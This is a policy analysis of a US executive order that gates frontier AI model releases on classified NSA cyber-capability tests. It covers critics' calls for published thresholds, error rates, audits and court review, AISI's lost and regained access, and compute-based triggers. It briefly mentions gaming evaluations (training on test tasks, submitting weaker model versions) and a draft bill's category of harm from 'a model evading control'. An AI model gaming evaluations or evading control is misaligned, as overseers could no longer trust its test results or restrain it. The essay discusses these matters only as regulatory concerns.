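A week later Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the legal publication Lawfare (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). The journalist Timothy B. Lee had described it the same way in June (Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner bases this view on the June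 controls on Anthropic and on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to release to everyone until the government asked for a limited launch. The administration allowed a broad launch on 8 July. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that a company that has just watched a rival lose its product isn't free to refuse such a request.

This is persuasive evidence of the government's leverage, but weaker evidence about the framework, because all of those events took place before the framework was finished. The government had controlled two companies' releases without it. The framework could have added a set of rules, but only the participants know whether it did.

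Calling this arrangement "licensing" overstates the protection it gives developers. An ordinary licensing scheme has published criteria and a way to appeal. The executive order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misclassified its model can't use the order to challenge the decision.

Conner thinks a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but he wants Congress to attach compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He worries that without published criteria, an administration could secretly make one party's national committee a trusted partner and leave out the other's. The administration also had a separate quarrel with Anthropic. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March. Nobody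 has shown that the quarrel influenced the June controls, but outsiders can't easily rule it out without published criteria. Anthropic and the Commerce Department also negotiated the end of those controls in private, so the next company can't learn from the case what it would have to do to get controls lifted.

No public version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December. The administration had turned to a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six companies signed in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is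 to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and a committee of its board should review compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors will check the companies' controls, but the Accord does not assign them to check the NSA's threshold.

Congress could make some of this compulsory. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that Democrats will try when they take control next year, with help from some Republicans. Trump, however, has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

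### What secrecy protects

There are two good reasons to keep the test secret. First, developers can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, as OpenAI feared it had done with GPT-6 Astra and ExploitBench. A high score is then weak evidence of how the model will perform on new tasks. Second, classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a critic of the order, accepts this second reason in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026).

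Hickok objects that almost nobody can check the result. Companies that take part will presumably learn their own scores, but smaller developers, academics and journalists won't know what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and leaves records that courts and independent experts can eventually review.

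The error rate matters most for models near the threshold. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model's true rate is 45%, so it should not be covered. On a test of 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and the model has an 18% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. On 400 tasks, the chance is under 3%. The NSA could publish the number of tasks and an estimated error rate without revealing any tasks, so neither reason for secrecy justifies withholding these figures.

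The government could probably publish the threshold and still keep the tests secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy points to export controls, where for decades the government published limits on things such as encryption key length and computer performance but kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI, with a public threshold that tells developers whether to expect a review. A developer might try to score just under a published limit, but that is difficult on tasks it has never seen.

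Consistency is harder to show without revealing the tasks. The NSA could publish a cryptographic hash of the whole test before using it, as Anthropic did with its unpublished flaw reports. An auditor with a security clearance could later confirm that the NSA had used the same test and threshold for two companies' models. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists would like to use as assessors could do this, though it would take some time and money. The Federation bases its idea on FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services.

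### Losing and regaining a British check

AISI, the British testing institute, had been one of the few bodies outside the United States to test new American models before release and publish the results. It lost some of that access in September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI its restricted model Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September, although comparable American bodies got it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

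Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official, quoted by ITPro, told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so either US authorities had already finished testing it or the policy was less uniform than the official claimed.

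ITPro attributes the Mythos 5.1 refusal to Anthropic, but Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says a White House order prompted it. The difference matters because a company choosing its own testers raises different problems from a government choosing them for it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Reuters received no immediate reply from the White House or the two companies, according to its article *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. By December AISI was at least publishing results on OpenAI's newest models, including how GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. It isn't clear whether AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

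AISI's access to models is a weak check on the US government's threshold, because the US can have that access withdrawn by asking. The models AISI most needs to test are also the ones the US is most likely to hold back. Still, a few weeks without access may have done little damage.

Hickok wrote in June that the administration had told CAISI, the US government's civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments. She was repeating a news report, which remains unconfirmed. CAISI and AISI later published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which doesn't fit a complete ban. But Kimi K3 is Chinese, and the ban may have covered only American models. That would still have removed the public results that matter most for restrictions on those models.

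### Scores, judgement and computing power

A benchmark score is only one possible trigger. Anthropic relied on its own judgement when it restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under its Preparedness Framework. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model shouldn't be classified this way.

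| Trigger | What it measures | How a developer can game it | Who can audit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark score | Success on chosen tasks under set conditions | Train on the tasks, or submit a weaker version of the model | Anyone if the test is public, only cleared staff if it is classified |
| Developer's judgement | Everything the company knows, including expert tests and safeguards | Reinterpret the threshold when a model reaches it | Outside evaluators, as far as the company lets them in |
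| Training compute | The effort that went into training, as a rough guide to ability | Stay just under the limit and gain ability in other ways | A regulator with the training records, while others can only estimate |

Compute has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before training begins. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

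A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it over the 10²⁵ limit and under the presumption. A model with 150 billion parameters trained on the same data would need 0.9 × 10²⁵ and fall below the limit, though it might be nearly as capable. The limit also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that just reaches the limit today could be matched two years later with an eighth of the compute.

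A more basic problem with using training compute to decide access is that it doesn't measure safeguards or distinguish skill at hacking from skill at law. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model and so have the same training compute, yet one was on general sale and the other was not. Compute is better suited to deciding which developers must have their models tested.

The strength of a company's judgement is that it can take all of these things into account. In Astra's case, the expert-led tests were more informative about the danger than a perfect benchmark score. But the company also interprets its own thresholds. Anthropic's narrow reading of its CB-2 threshold for biological weapons may well have been a sensible correction rather than a convenient one, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the evidence.

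Benchmark scores are the easiest of the three to dispute if the test is public, because someone else can rerun it. Keeping the test classified removes most of this advantage. The order therefore combines a benchmark's narrowness with a private judgement's lack of outside scrutiny.

### What makes a decision contestable

People outside the decision can contest it only if they can show it is wrong and someone has the power to reverse it. Anthropic addressed the second condition in a draft bill it showed to members of Congress in October. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine models regularly and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The department could then ask a judge to block a release. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion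 in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control.

The bill concerns harm that a model could foreseeably cause, so a court need not wait for it to happen. Punto Informatico overlooks this when it calls the bill almost useless because none of the year's AI incidents caused that much harm. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. In April 2026 Anthropic feared a wave of attacks over the following months, and a judge might not have considered that imminent.

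A judge, or anyone else reviewing the case, would also need four pieces of information.

A decision to restrict access should rest on a threshold stated before the test. A developer can dispute a threshold such as "completes at least 30% of the attacks in a set of 200." OpenAI's Critical threshold leaves more room for argument about whether a model has met it, because it refers to "many" well-defended systems.

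A rule that restricts access based on benchmark scores should name the public model it uses for comparison, so that officials can't quietly choose a weaker one when they want a large gap. Without a comparison, a fixed threshold will eventually cover every new frontier model, including ones no more dangerous than a model anyone can download. The required gap between the two models' scores also has to be larger than chance variation. If each model attempts 100 separate tasks and both succeed about half the time, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance. With ten attempts each, the figure is about 44 points. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing the results task by task can detect smaller differences.

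The test conditions include the model version, whether safeguards were on, the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts and who ran the test. The version matters because results can come from a weaker checkpoint, as AISI's first results for Mythos Preview did. A government can disclose these conditions and still keep the test tasks secret.

The decision needs a review date, because both the public models and the tests change quickly. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by six or seven months in hacking, so a restriction based on a capability gap should come up for review well before six months have passed. If the restriction lapsed unless officials repeated the comparison by that date, the people who had the test would have to show that the gap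 still existed.
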